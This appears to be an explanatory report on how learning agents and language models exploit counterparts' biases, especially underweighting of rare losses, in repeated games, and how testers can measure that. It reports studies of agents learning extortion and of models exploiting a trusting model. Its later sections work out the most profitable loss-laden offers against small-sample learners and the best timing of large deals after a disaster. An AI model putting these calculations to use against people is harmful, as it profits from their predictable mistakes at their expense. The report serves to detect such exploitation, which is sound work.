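# How learning agents exploit predictable biases in repeated games, and how to detect it

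## What counts as exploiting a bias in a repeated game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result also depends on what the others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision repeatedly. For example, two firms set prices every morning, a buyer and a seller renew a contract every month, or a bidder meets the same rivals in thousands of online auctions. Repetition lets players learn about each other, including what mistakes the other side makes. If a mistake recurs, an opponent can predict it. For instance, someone who acts as if rare disasters will not happen will keep accepting deals that risk one.

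Many of these players are now programs. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms to make such decisions. A program that learns from its results may come to profit from the other player's mistakes. In this report, the agent is the learning player under suspicion, and the counterpart is the player whose bias it may exploit. The counterpart can be a person or another machine. Theoretical papers usually call the agent the "optimizer" and the counterpart the "learner", which is confusing because both may be learning. A behavioural bias is a systematic, predictable departure from the choice that would serve a player best.

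### One round and many

The stage game is the single round that is repeated. Suppose a seller offers a contract each month, and a buyer accepts or refuses without knowing which of two versions it is. The safe version is always worth 1 to the buyer. The risky version pays the buyer 2 with probability 19 in 20 and costs the buyer 58 with probability 1 in 20, so it is worth −1 on average. The seller earns more from selling the risky version, and loses a little by preparing a safe contract that the buyer refuses. Each cell below shows the seller's average payoff first and the buyer's second.

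| | Buyer accepts | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Seller offers the safe contract | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Seller offers the risky contract | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. The buyer's best response is to accept the safe contract and refuse the risky one. The seller does better with the risky contract whether the buyer accepts or refuses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. This game has only one, in which the seller offers the risky contract, the buyer refuses, and both get nothing, although they could have had 2 and 1 if the seller had offered the safe contract and the buyer had accepted.

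Players can also randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, because anything else gives the opponent a pattern to exploit.

### What a learning agent adjusts

A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, its running estimate of what that action will bring. After every round it corrects the number. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the rule as

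$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight on future rewards. If no situation carries over from one round to the next, as in the repeated game between users and creators of AI systems in *Trust or Check?* (2026), the rule gets simpler and the future term can go. Say the seller's estimate for the risky contract stands at 2, a sale brings in 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is 2.1. If the buyer keeps accepting, it climbs towards 3. Nothing in the calculation refers to the buyer, let alone to a bias; there is only a number that goes up.

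Such an agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. Machine-learning researchers call the first behavior "exploitation" and the second "exploration". Exploitation in this sense does not imply taking advantage of anyone.

A language model can learn during a game without any change to its weights, because its prompt contains the record of play. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 scripted bots. Each round was a new query containing the rules and the complete history so far. One bot mostly played whatever beat its opponent's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 reached a near-optimal win rate against the simpler bots sooner than human players did. But the prompt told the models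 to consider the opponent's strategy, so the result doesn't show whether they would look for weaknesses on their own.

### Stackelberg value and the two kinds of regret

To say that an agent earns "too much" from a counterpart, one needs to know how much it could earn from a counterpart with no bias at all. The usual yardstick is the Stackelberg value: the most a player can earn per round by announcing a fixed mixed strategy to which the other best responds. Write $u_A$ and $u_C$ for the payoffs of agent and counterpart, $\sigma$ for the agent's mixed strategy and $b$ for the counterpart's action. Then

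$$V = \max_{\sigma,\,b}\; u_A(\sigma,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \in \arg\max_{b'} u_C(\sigma,b').$$

In the contract game, the buyer will accept as long as the risky version comes up no more than half the time. At exactly half, the buyer is indifferent, and the convention is to break the tie in the announcer's favour. A seller who announces an even mix therefore earns the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5, compared with 0 in equilibrium. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out that a player's Stackelberg value is never lower than its Nash equilibrium payoff and is often higher. So an agent can earn much more than its equilibrium payoff against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

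Regret looks at the game from the other chair. It measures how much a player left on the table. External regret is how much more the counterpart would have earned over $T$ rounds by playing the best single action throughout:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_C(a_t,b) - u_C(a_t,b_t)\right]$$

Swap regret allows a finer correction. Take any function $\pi$ that replaces each action by another (or by itself), apply it to every round in which the counterpart used that action, and find the function that would have helped most:

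$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_C(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u_C(a_t,b_t)\right]$$

External regret is the special case in which $\pi$ sends every action to the same replacement, as *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) notes. Swap regret can be much larger. Suppose that in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent plays each move 100 times and the counterpart ties every round. Any fixed move would have won 100 rounds, lost 100 and tied 100, for a total of 0. The counterpart also got 0, so its external regret is zero. But because both played the same move in every round, replacing the counterpart's rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won all 300 rounds, so its swap regret is 300.

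A learning method has "no regret" in either sense if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero. The distinction matters because an agent can earn at most about the Stackelberg value per round against a counterpart with low swap regret, but can earn strictly more in some games against some methods with low external regret. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) summarises both results and adds that a counterpart with a limited budget cannot guarantee low regret of either kind.

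### A definition in three parts

An agent exploits a counterpart's bias when three things are true:

1. The agent's play depends on the bias. Facing the same counterpart without the bias, it would have played differently.
2. The agent earns more because of that difference.
3. The counterpart ends up worse off than a stated benchmark.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar definition for private information, in which an agent conditions its policy on something only it knows, gains by doing so, and leaves others or the group worse off. In the paper's bargaining experiment, a supplier knew the most that the purchaser would pay. A bias differs from ignorance, since the buyer in the contract game could read the full odds and still give the 1-in-20 loss too little weight.

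*Fig* (2026), a study of behaviour among multiple agents, uses "exploitation" differently, to mean taking advantage of a loophole or a gap between the stated rules and the rules as enforced. This is distinct from exploiting a bias, because an agent can exploit a counterpart's bias while following every rule, and can also abuse a loophole when its counterpart has no bias.

### Four cases

A chess player who beats a weaker opponent by making the best move in every position wins by skill. The first condition fails because the opponent's habits don't affect the choice of moves. If the stronger player instead steers towards knight endings because this opponent always misplays them, all three conditions hold, with the benchmark being how the opponent would do without that weakness. The chess example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which uses it to distinguish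 harmless advantage-taking from the unfair kind that interests moral philosophers. The three-part definition covers both kinds, since it describes what happened and leaves the question of whether it was wrong for later.

A high score is weak evidence for the first condition, even when the opponent seems easy to exploit. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training an agent once against a partner who always cooperated and once against a partner who always defected. The agent learned to defect every time in both cases. The paper counts its defection against the cooperator as an ability to exploit, but since the agent ended up playing the same way against both partners, its play does not seem to have depended on the cooperator's generosity.

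In the second case, a partner adapts and both sides gain. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They first trained an agent on a wide range of partners until it could adapt to a new one within a single 100-round game. Then they froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, using the first agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating more.

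The final pairing loosely meets the first two conditions, since each agent responds to a predictable tendency in the other and profits from it. It fails the third if the benchmark is mutual defection. The frozen agent's case is harder to judge, because it got less than it would have from full mutual cooperation, but not necessarily less than it would have from mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar human example, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one.

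The third case is the seller from the table, facing a buyer who ignores the 1-in-20 loss and accepts everything. If the seller switches from an even mix to offering only the risky contract because this buyer never walks away, its average earnings rise from 2.5 to 3 per round, while the buyer's fall from 0 to −1. All three conditions hold. Payoffs already received can hide this for a long time, since about 54% of such buyers would get through the first year without a loss, each 24 points ahead. The test therefore has to use average payoffs, which include losses that have not happened yet. A seller that offered the risky contract to everyone, including careful buyers, would do this buyer the same harm but fail the first condition. The contract would still be a bad product and worth stopping, but offering it would not be evidence that the agent had detected anyone's bias.

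Last, an agent can profit from a bias by accident. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models announce their moves before playing group games. A single Llama model among four GPT models earned 0.82 on average, while the GPT models earned 2.37. Among Claude models, Llama earned 0.02 and the majority earned 2.62. A lone Claude model among GPT models had no such disadvantage. The paper attributes Llama's lower earnings to its trusting the announcements when the other models did not. It calls Llama "systematically exploited", which looks right on the second and third conditions. The first condition is uncertain, because the majority models may have played exactly as they would have among themselves. Testing this would require replacing Llama with a version that discounts announcements and checking whether the other models change their play. The large gaps also occurred in only one game, Diners;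 in the other games, they were 0.45 or less.

### Why intent is not part of the definition

"By accident" here means that the agent's play did not depend on the bias, whether or not the agent had a plan. The Q-learning seller has only a table of estimates and no plans, but it can still meet all three conditions because a different buyer would have led to different estimates. Requiring intent would exclude the simplest learners by definition.

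Intent would also be hard to establish in agents that can talk. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines broken links between what language models observe, what they believe about an opponent and what they do. A model may act on a counterpart's weakness without ever mentioning it, or mention it and not act. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can exploit someone by mistake. Intent may well matter for blame, but the counterpart's loss is the same with or without it, and an experiment can test whether play changes when the bias is removed.

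### How the benchmark changes the verdict

Now suppose the seller always gives careful buyers the safe contract but gives the careless buyer the risky one 40% of the time. The seller earns 2.4 per round from the careless buyer, up from 2, and that buyer gets 0.2. Is this exploitation?

Measured against the outside option, which is what the buyer gets by refusing, the seller is not exploiting the buyer, because 0.2 is better than 0. The buyer's equilibrium payoff is also 0, so that benchmark gives the same result. The seller's payoff of 2.4 is far above its own equilibrium payoff of 0, but still below its Stackelberg value of 2.5, which it could have earned from a clear-sighted buyer by announcing its mix openly. Measured against a matched control, meaning a simulated counterpart identical except that the bias has been removed, the seller is exploiting the buyer. Careful buyers get 1 from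 this same seller, so the careless buyer loses 0.8 a round through carelessness. If the seller raised the risky share to 60%, the buyer's payoff would fall to −0.2, the seller's would rise to 2.6, and all of these benchmarks would indicate exploitation.

The outside option is a simple benchmark and hard to dispute. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), which pits profit-seeking attackers against AI agents in economic games, treats a deal strictly worse than refusal as direct evidence that an agent is exploitable. This test fails in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, because the loser pays nothing and gets nothing, the same as if it had not bid. So the paper uses the attacker's surplus there. If the item is worth 30 to both bidders, a surplus above 25 means the attacker won with a bid below 5. The loser could have won by bidding 5 and kept 25, and regret measures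 that missed profit.

The Stackelberg value can also be easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Hartline's review stresses that no known method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, and many games have several equilibria, so the tester has to choose one. Computing the Stackelberg value means solving one modest optimisation problem for each of the counterpart's actions. This requires knowing the counterpart's payoffs, which the tester often has to guess when the counterpart is human.

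## Measuring whether a player underweights rare events

To show that the seller in the contract game exploits the buyer's carelessness about the 1-in-20 loss, a tester first has to show that the buyer is careless. A run of accepted contracts isn't enough, because a buyer who hasn't yet learned the odds or who likes to gamble would accept them too. The bias at issue is underweighting of rare events, which means choosing as if they were less likely than they are. Psychologists have measured it for more than twenty years, and whether people show it depends heavily on how they learned the odds.

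### Described odds and experienced odds

When people read the odds, they usually overweight rare events. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains such choices by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight. Researchers infer this weight from people's choices, and it can differ from the probability. When the probability is small, the weight tends to exceed it. In the original study, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same (recounted in Erev and Marx, 2023, *Humans as intuitive classifiers*).

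In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between two buttons, learning the odds only from what each press earned. One button always paid 3. The other paid 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The rare event was getting nothing. In this experiment 63% of participants chose the riskier button, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's study, where people read a description of the same two options.

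*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) separated the effect of repetition from the effect of experience, using 100 students and six problems. Half the students read the odds. The other half clicked on two buttons for as long as they liked, at no cost, and then made a single choice for real money. The table gives the percentage who chose the option with the higher average payoff. An option listed with a probability pays nothing the rest of the time.

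| Higher average | Lower average | Read the odds | Sampled the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) | 3 for certain | 36 | 88 |
| 4 (20%) | 3 (25%) | 64 | 44 |
| −3 for certain | −32 (10%) | 64 | 28 |
| −3 for certain | −4 (80%) | 28 | 56 |
| 32 (10%) | 3 for certain | 48 | 20 |
| 32 (2.5%) | 3 (25%) | 64 | 12 |

Every difference is in the direction that underweighting predicts, and only the one in the second row was not statistically significant. So the bias can appear without repeated choices, as long as people learn from experience.

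Sampling error explains part of the gap. The students stopped after a median of 15 clicks, about seven per option, and of the 25 whose options included a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw that outcome. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explained the whole gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that it explained only part. Repeated games support their view, because over 100 rounds with full feedback the chance of never seeing a 10% event is about 3 in 100,000, yet people still choose as if it were rarer than it is.

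They do so even when they have also read the odds. In an experiment that Erev and Marx describe, participants chose 25 times between a guaranteed 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with probability 1% and otherwise 1. Both options are worth 2 on average. Participants chose the gamble 55% of the time in the first five trials, before any feedback, and 41% of the time once feedback began, although the feedback gave them no new information about the odds. The buyer in the contract game is in much the same position, having both read the terms and experienced a long run of good months.

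### The small-sample model

A small-sample learner is a model of a player who recalls a few past rounds at random and picks the option that did best in them. Suppose each round offers a choice between 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The gamble loses 0.1 on average. The player has seen many rounds and recalls five of them.

The chance that all five were wins is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. In that case the gamble's recalled average is 1 and the player takes it. If at least one was a loss, the recalled total is at most 4 − 10 = −6 and the player declines. So this player takes a losing gamble 59% of the time, without misremembering anything or holding any belief about probabilities.

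For an event of probability $p$ and a sample of $k$ rounds, the chance that the sample contains no such event is $(1-p)^k$:

| Probability of the event | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each round, most samples of six or fewer recalled rounds won't include one. The limit is 13 rounds for a 5% chance and 68 for a 1% chance, so a player with quite a good memory can still neglect a 1% risk.

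A larger sample does not always lead to better choices. A player who recalls ten rounds takes the gamble 35% of the time, but one who recalls twelve takes it 66% of the time, because eleven wins outweigh a single loss of 10. The table gives the chance that a player recalls no losses, which equals the chance of taking the gamble only if one remembered loss is enough to deter the player.

If the signs are reversed, so that the gamble loses 1 with probability 0.9 and wins 10 with probability 0.1, a player who recalls five rounds usually declines it, even though it is worth 0.1 on average. The player takes it only when the recalled rounds include a win, which happens 41% of the time. Relying on so few rounds therefore makes the player appear too willing to risk rare losses and too reluctant to gamble on rare gains.

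Erev and Marx report that models simulating choices from small samples of past rounds won four competitions to predict human choices. One version, the Partially Attentive Sampler, has just two parameters: the number of rounds recalled and a tendency to consider only some of the options. The model describes choices and does not imply that people retrieve five memories and average them, and other mechanisms produce the same overall rate.

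### Paired tasks

A tester should use both a task where the rare event is a loss and one where it is a gain. Underweighting pushes choices towards the gamble in the first and away from it in the second, whereas a taste for risk would raise the gambling rate in both, as would, probably, boredom with a constant payoff of 0. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025) built this pairing into two-player games, Rare Disasters and Rare Treasures, in *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*.

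Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave the pair to people and language models, along with two tasks that have no rare events. Each player faced one task for 100 rounds, starting with no information about the payoffs and seeing after each choice what both options had paid. The 110 people earned a fee and a chance of a bonus that rose with their score. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 40 simulated players per task for each model and each way of presenting the history. In the "chat" version, earlier rounds were earlier messages in the conversation. In the "record" version, every new prompt also listed all past choices and payoffs. The last five columns show the percentage of choices that went to option B.

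| Task | Option A | Option B | People | Gemini, chat | Gemini, record | GPT, chat | GPT, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 | 71 | 85 | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| Rare gain | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 | 28 | 14 | 16 | 49 | 33 |
| Payoffs rise together | 6 (50%) or 0 | 8 (50%) or 0 | 91 | 67 | 96 | 59 | 77 |
| Payoffs alternate | 6 (50%) or 0 | 9 (50%) or 0 | 65 | 50 | 61 | 51 | 53 |

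Subtracting the rare-gain rate from the rare-loss rate gives a rough index of the bias, and a general taste for risk cannot inflate this difference. For people it is 43 points. For Gemini it is 71 in chat and 58 with the record, and for GPT it is 33 in chat and 57 with the record. On average, the models showed the same bias as people, and it was stronger in every case except GPT in chat.

A small-sample learner who recalls three rounds would produce 73% on the rare loss and 27% on the rare gain, close to the human figures. This does not establish that people recall three rounds, because the same learner would choose B half the time in the last task, where B pays only in rounds when A does not, and people chose it 65% of the time. A mixture of players with different sample sizes may fit better than any single sample size.

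The 71% should be compared with how often an unbiased player would gamble if they also had to learn the odds. The gamble loses only 0.1 a round on average, so a player with perfect memory of 100 rounds would still find that it had come out ahead 45% of the time. Against that benchmark, people's excess gambling is about 26 percentage points. A player who knew the odds and maximized expected value would never take the rare-loss gamble, so that benchmark would count all 71 points as excess.

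A larger loss makes the test cleaner. With a loss of 20 instead of 10, the perfect-memory player would see the gamble ahead after 100 rounds only about 2% of the time, while a player who recalls five rounds would still accept 59% of the time. Varying the loss also measures the size of the bias. Taking the gamble over 0 makes sense only if the probability of losing 10 is below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. For a loss of 20, the threshold is 4.8%. A player with a fixed decision weight of 6% would accept losses up to about 15 and refuse anything much larger, whereas the five-round player's acceptance rate would not change. Real players will probably fall somewhere in between, but the tester can judge which account fits better by how steeply acceptance falls as the loss grows.

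Language models often choose an option because of its name or place in the list, which can spoil the measurement. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured certain card decks in the first round, before it had any feedback. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The tester should therefore vary the order of options across players, as Horowitz and Plonsky did in their experiment, and check first-round choices separately.

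The measurement also depends on the feedback the player gets. If a player sees only the payoff of the option it chose, an early large loss may make it avoid the gamble permanently, and the tester will mistake its lack of information for caution. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, call this the hot stove effect and note that it is much weaker in people than in simple learning models. Showing the payoff of the rejected option avoids the problem, though many deployed systems never reveal it.

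### The rounds after a rare event

The paired tasks measure how strong the bias is overall. To find out how the bias works, the tester needs the choices that follow each rare event. If the rare event has a 10% chance of occurring each round, 100 rounds yield about ten events per player, or about 400 from 40 players. At 1%, they yield about one per player, so the tester needs many more rounds.

Erev and Roth proposed that people underweight rare events because they give extra weight to recent results. They predicted choices in a range of games using the Q-learning update without its term for future rewards, and applied it to every option, whether or not the player chose it. They took the learning rate, 0.45, from earlier experiments. At that rate, results more than five rounds old carry 5% of the total weight, so a rare event soon has little effect on the prediction.

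Suppose the gamble's estimate is 1 after a long run of wins, and the gamble then loses 10. The estimate drops to −3.95, then rises to −1.72 after one more win, −0.50 after two, and 0.18 after three. A player with these estimates tends to avoid the gamble for three rounds and then return to it.

People respond least to a rare event three rounds after it happens. At that point, they were most likely to gamble in the rare-loss task and least likely to gamble in the rare-gain task. Their sensitivity then climbs, as if the event were becoming due again, and peaks 11 to 16 rounds after the event in the data that Erev and Marx review. Researchers call this pattern the wavy recency effect, and fading memory alone can't explain it.

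Erev and Marx attribute the dip to players searching for similar past situations. Suppose a player looks for earlier moments when the last three payoffs were the same as now, and picks the option that paid best in the rounds that followed them. In round 64 of a rare-loss task, a player who has just seen three wins can draw on about 44 such moments, and the gamble comes out ahead over them with probability 0.495. If one of the last three payoffs was a loss, there are only about five similar moments, and the gamble comes out ahead with probability of roughly 0.6. A player who has just had a loss therefore has less relevant experience and is more likely to neglect the rare loss. The calculation treats all rounds more than three after a loss alike, so it does not account for the later peak.

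The second human pattern is called "surprise triggers change". After an unusual result, people become more likely to switch, even when the result favoured what they had just done. In Horowitz and Plonsky's rare-loss task, people who had declined the gamble switched to it 48% of the time when it had just paid 1, and 58% of the time when it had just lost 10. People who had taken it switched away 22% of the time after a win and 33% after a loss. The same effect appeared in the rare-gain task, where 67% of those who had just won 10 from the gamble switched away in the next round, compared with 48% of those who had just lost 1.

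Neither pattern appeared in the language models. After a loss of 10, they mostly refused the gamble for one round, then almost entirely returned to it in the next. Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice with what an imaginary player would choose by always picking the option that gave the higher payoff in the previous round. Averaged over the four tasks, the models' choices matched this player's 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people's choices. In the task with alternating payoffs, both models in chat matched it every time. Including the full record in the prompt made only a modest difference, although a model could have used it to calculate the averages directly.

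In the rare-gain chat condition, 92% of GPT's choices fit win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that keeps an option only after a positive payoff. Option A always gives 0 and B usually gives −1, so a player following the rule mostly alternates between them and chooses B about 53% of the time. GPT's rate of 49% looks like indifference between the options when taken alone, but GPT was probably not weighing the chance of winning 10 at all.

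### Equal averages, different weaknesses

Two players with the same rates on the paired tasks can be vulnerable to different opponents. For example, a last-outcome player and a small-sample learner who recalls one round chosen at random from the whole history both accept the gamble 90% of the time in the rare-loss task.

Now suppose an agent controls when the losses come and makes the gamble alternate between a gain of 1 and a loss of 10. The last-outcome player accepts after every win and declines after every loss, so it takes every loss, misses every win, and loses 5 a round on average. The random-recall player accepts half the time regardless of what is coming and loses an average of 2.25 a round. Both players still accept half of the offers, even though the last-outcome player loses more than twice as much.

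The alternation might well backfire against a person. Someone who looks for sequences could notice the pattern, accept only the wins and earn 0.5 a round. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people would pick up such patterns and the models would not, though they did not test this. It might work better against people to leave the losses to chance and propose the largest deals about three rounds after a disaster, when the wavy recency effect makes them least wary. A last-outcome player would also accept a deal then, but no more readily than after any other win. This difference shows only in the order of choices, so a learner model, such as a neural network fitted to a player's past choices, needs the full sequence.

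### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are old models. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested models released that year on the repeated rare-loss and rare-gain tasks. The most similar experiments have produced mixed results.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between pairs of gambles. The models saw either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. To summarise the choices, the researchers used a weighting function from prospect theory:

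$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, probabilities count at face value. Lower values inflate small probabilities and higher values shrink them. For people who read the odds, $\gamma$ was 0.79, which turns a 10% chance into about 15%. For the leading reasoning models choosing from lists, it was between 0.99 and 1.00. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 departed further from expected value, and for most of them the fit implied overweighting of rare events. The researchers warn against treating these parameters as precise estimates. Each choice was also a single decision from a finished list, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would respond if payoffs arrived one by one.

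An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), found the opposite distortion. In a gambling task with coloured boxes, all the models tested treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, and did so more than people. The tasks and the fitted models differ, so neither result refutes the other, but they are a reason to measure each system on the task that matters.

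Not all models follow the last outcome. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets that might hold gold, in runs of 100 rounds. When both planets held gold a quarter of the time and the models' output was least random, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Nearly every run began with planet X, and most runs settled on one planet. Horowitz and Plonsky's results may differ because their models, unlike these, could see what the other option would have yielded, or because they tested different models. In a rare-loss task, a player this rigid might take the gamble almost always or almost never, depending on where it started. Averaging over shuffled positions could make such players look unbiased even though half of them incurred nearly every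 rare loss.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested late-2026 models, although the events it studied are not rare. Each of 11 models saw the records of two tools over at least 180 runs apiece, with one tool clearly more reliable. It then learned that the better tool had just failed by chance, and chose a tool for the next run. With an irrelevant note in memory, the models picked the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, so a single recent failure had little effect when they could see the record. When the note was a lesson that the same model had written about the failure, the rate rose to 11.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four others showed the effect clearly, while for the Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was small or absent. A written lesson can evidently give one unlucky run more influence than hundreds of recorded ones, so tests of how a deployed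 model treats rare events should include the memory system it uses.

Players with similar averages can also behave differently when they decide in pairs. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, another older model, in a foraging game. Players learned the risk of attack over 120 rounds, then chose locations in pairs. The model's fitted risk preference was within the human range, and paired models moved towards each other's preferences much as people did. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the models showed no detectable sign of doing so.

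## Calculating what a bias is worth to an opponent

Once a tester has measured a counterpart's bias, the next step is to calculate how much an opponent could earn from it. The tester can use the result to judge how large an effect to look for and whether an agent would have much incentive to learn to exploit the bias. The calculations below assume the opponent already knows how the counterpart chooses, so they don't show whether an agent would learn this by itself.

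### A constant offer to a small-sample learner

In the simplest case, an agent proposes the same deal every round. If the counterpart accepts, it receives 5 from the agent with probability $1-p$ and pays the agent 100 with probability $p$. If it refuses, nobody pays anything. The counterpart sees the outcome of every deal, including the ones it refused, and decides by recalling five past rounds at random. The figures that follow are original calculations from the small-sample model, not experimental results.

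One recalled loss of 100 outweighs four recalled gains of 5, so the counterpart accepts with probability $(1-p)^5$, the chance of recalling no losses. Each accepted deal earns the agent $100p - 5(1-p)$ on average, which simplifies to $105p - 5$. Its average gain per round is therefore

$$G(p) = (1-p)^5\,(105p - 5).$$

| Probability of the loss | Counterpart accepts | Agent's gain per accepted deal | Agent's gain per round |
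|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 59% | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 33% | 16 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 17% | 26.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 47.5 | 1.5 |

The agent loses money on average when the probability of the loss is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Its gain peaks at about 5.2 when the probability is 21%, then falls because the additional refusals outweigh the higher profit on accepted deals. At the peak, the counterpart turns down two deals out of three. Offers that the counterpart nearly always accepts earn the agent little, so a tester who looked only for those would miss the most profitable ones.

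All of the 5.2 comes from the bias. The Stackelberg value is the most the agent could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix to a best responder. Here it is zero, because a counterpart that knew the odds would refuse any deal with a loss probability above 1 in 21. The agent would earn little more against a counterpart that had to learn the odds. With perfect memory of 100 rounds, that counterpart would accept the 10% deal only about 2% of the time, and the agent would earn 0.1 a round from it instead of 3.2.

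For a counterpart that recalls $k$ rounds, the most profitable probability is $\frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{k}{21(k+1)}$. This formula applies only while one loss outweighs the other recalled rounds, which is true up to $k = 20$.

| Rounds recalled | Most profitable probability | Counterpart accepts | Agent's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 23.8 |
| 3 | 29% | 36% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 21% | 31% | 5.2 |
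| 10 | 13% | 24% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 9% | 14% | 0.7 |

The agent doesn't need to know $k$ precisely. If it sets the probability $p$ to 21% to suit a five-round player but meets a ten-round player, it earns 1.7 rather than a possible 2.2. Against a three-round player, it earns 8.3 rather than 9.1. An agent that tried a few values of $p$ and kept the best would get most of the possible gain without modeling its opponent's memory.

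### Fixed habits

A small-sample learner is at least partly random, but some players follow rules so rigid that an opponent can predict their next move with certainty. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) examines how much such a player can lose to an agent that knows how the player chooses moves but doesn't know the rules of the game. The agent sees the player's moves but never learns who won. The games are symmetric and zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and every move beats at least one move and loses to at least one other. An earlier algorithm could roughly tie any opponent under these conditions, and Blum and Dutz wanted one that would win nearly every round.

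Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors without knowing which move beats which, against a counterpart that commits the gambler's fallacy. The counterpart believes that whichever move the agent has used least is "overdue", and plays whatever beats that move. In rounds 1 to 3 the agent plays rock, paper and scissors, in that order. By round 3 scissors is the only unused move, so the counterpart plays rock, and the agent learns that rock beats scissors. In rounds 4 to 6 the agent plays all three again, leaving rock until last. The counterpart expects rock in round 6 and plays paper, and the agent learns that paper beats rock.

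The agent then plays rock and paper once more in rounds 7 and 8, which leaves scissors one play behind. From round 9 on, it plays only paper. Scissors stays overdue, so the counterpart keeps playing rock to beat it, and the agent wins every round.

Blum and Dutz found similar methods for other habits. The table gives the number of rounds the agent may fail to win in a game with $n$ moves. A myopic best responder plays whatever beats the agent's previous move. The win-stay, lose-shift player in this version switches to the next move in a fixed order after a loss or a tie. Follow-the-leader picks the move that would have done best against all the agent's past moves.

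| Counterpart's rule | General bound | 3 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best responder | $n+1$ | 4 | 11 |
| Gambler's fallacy | $3n-1$ | 8 | 29 |
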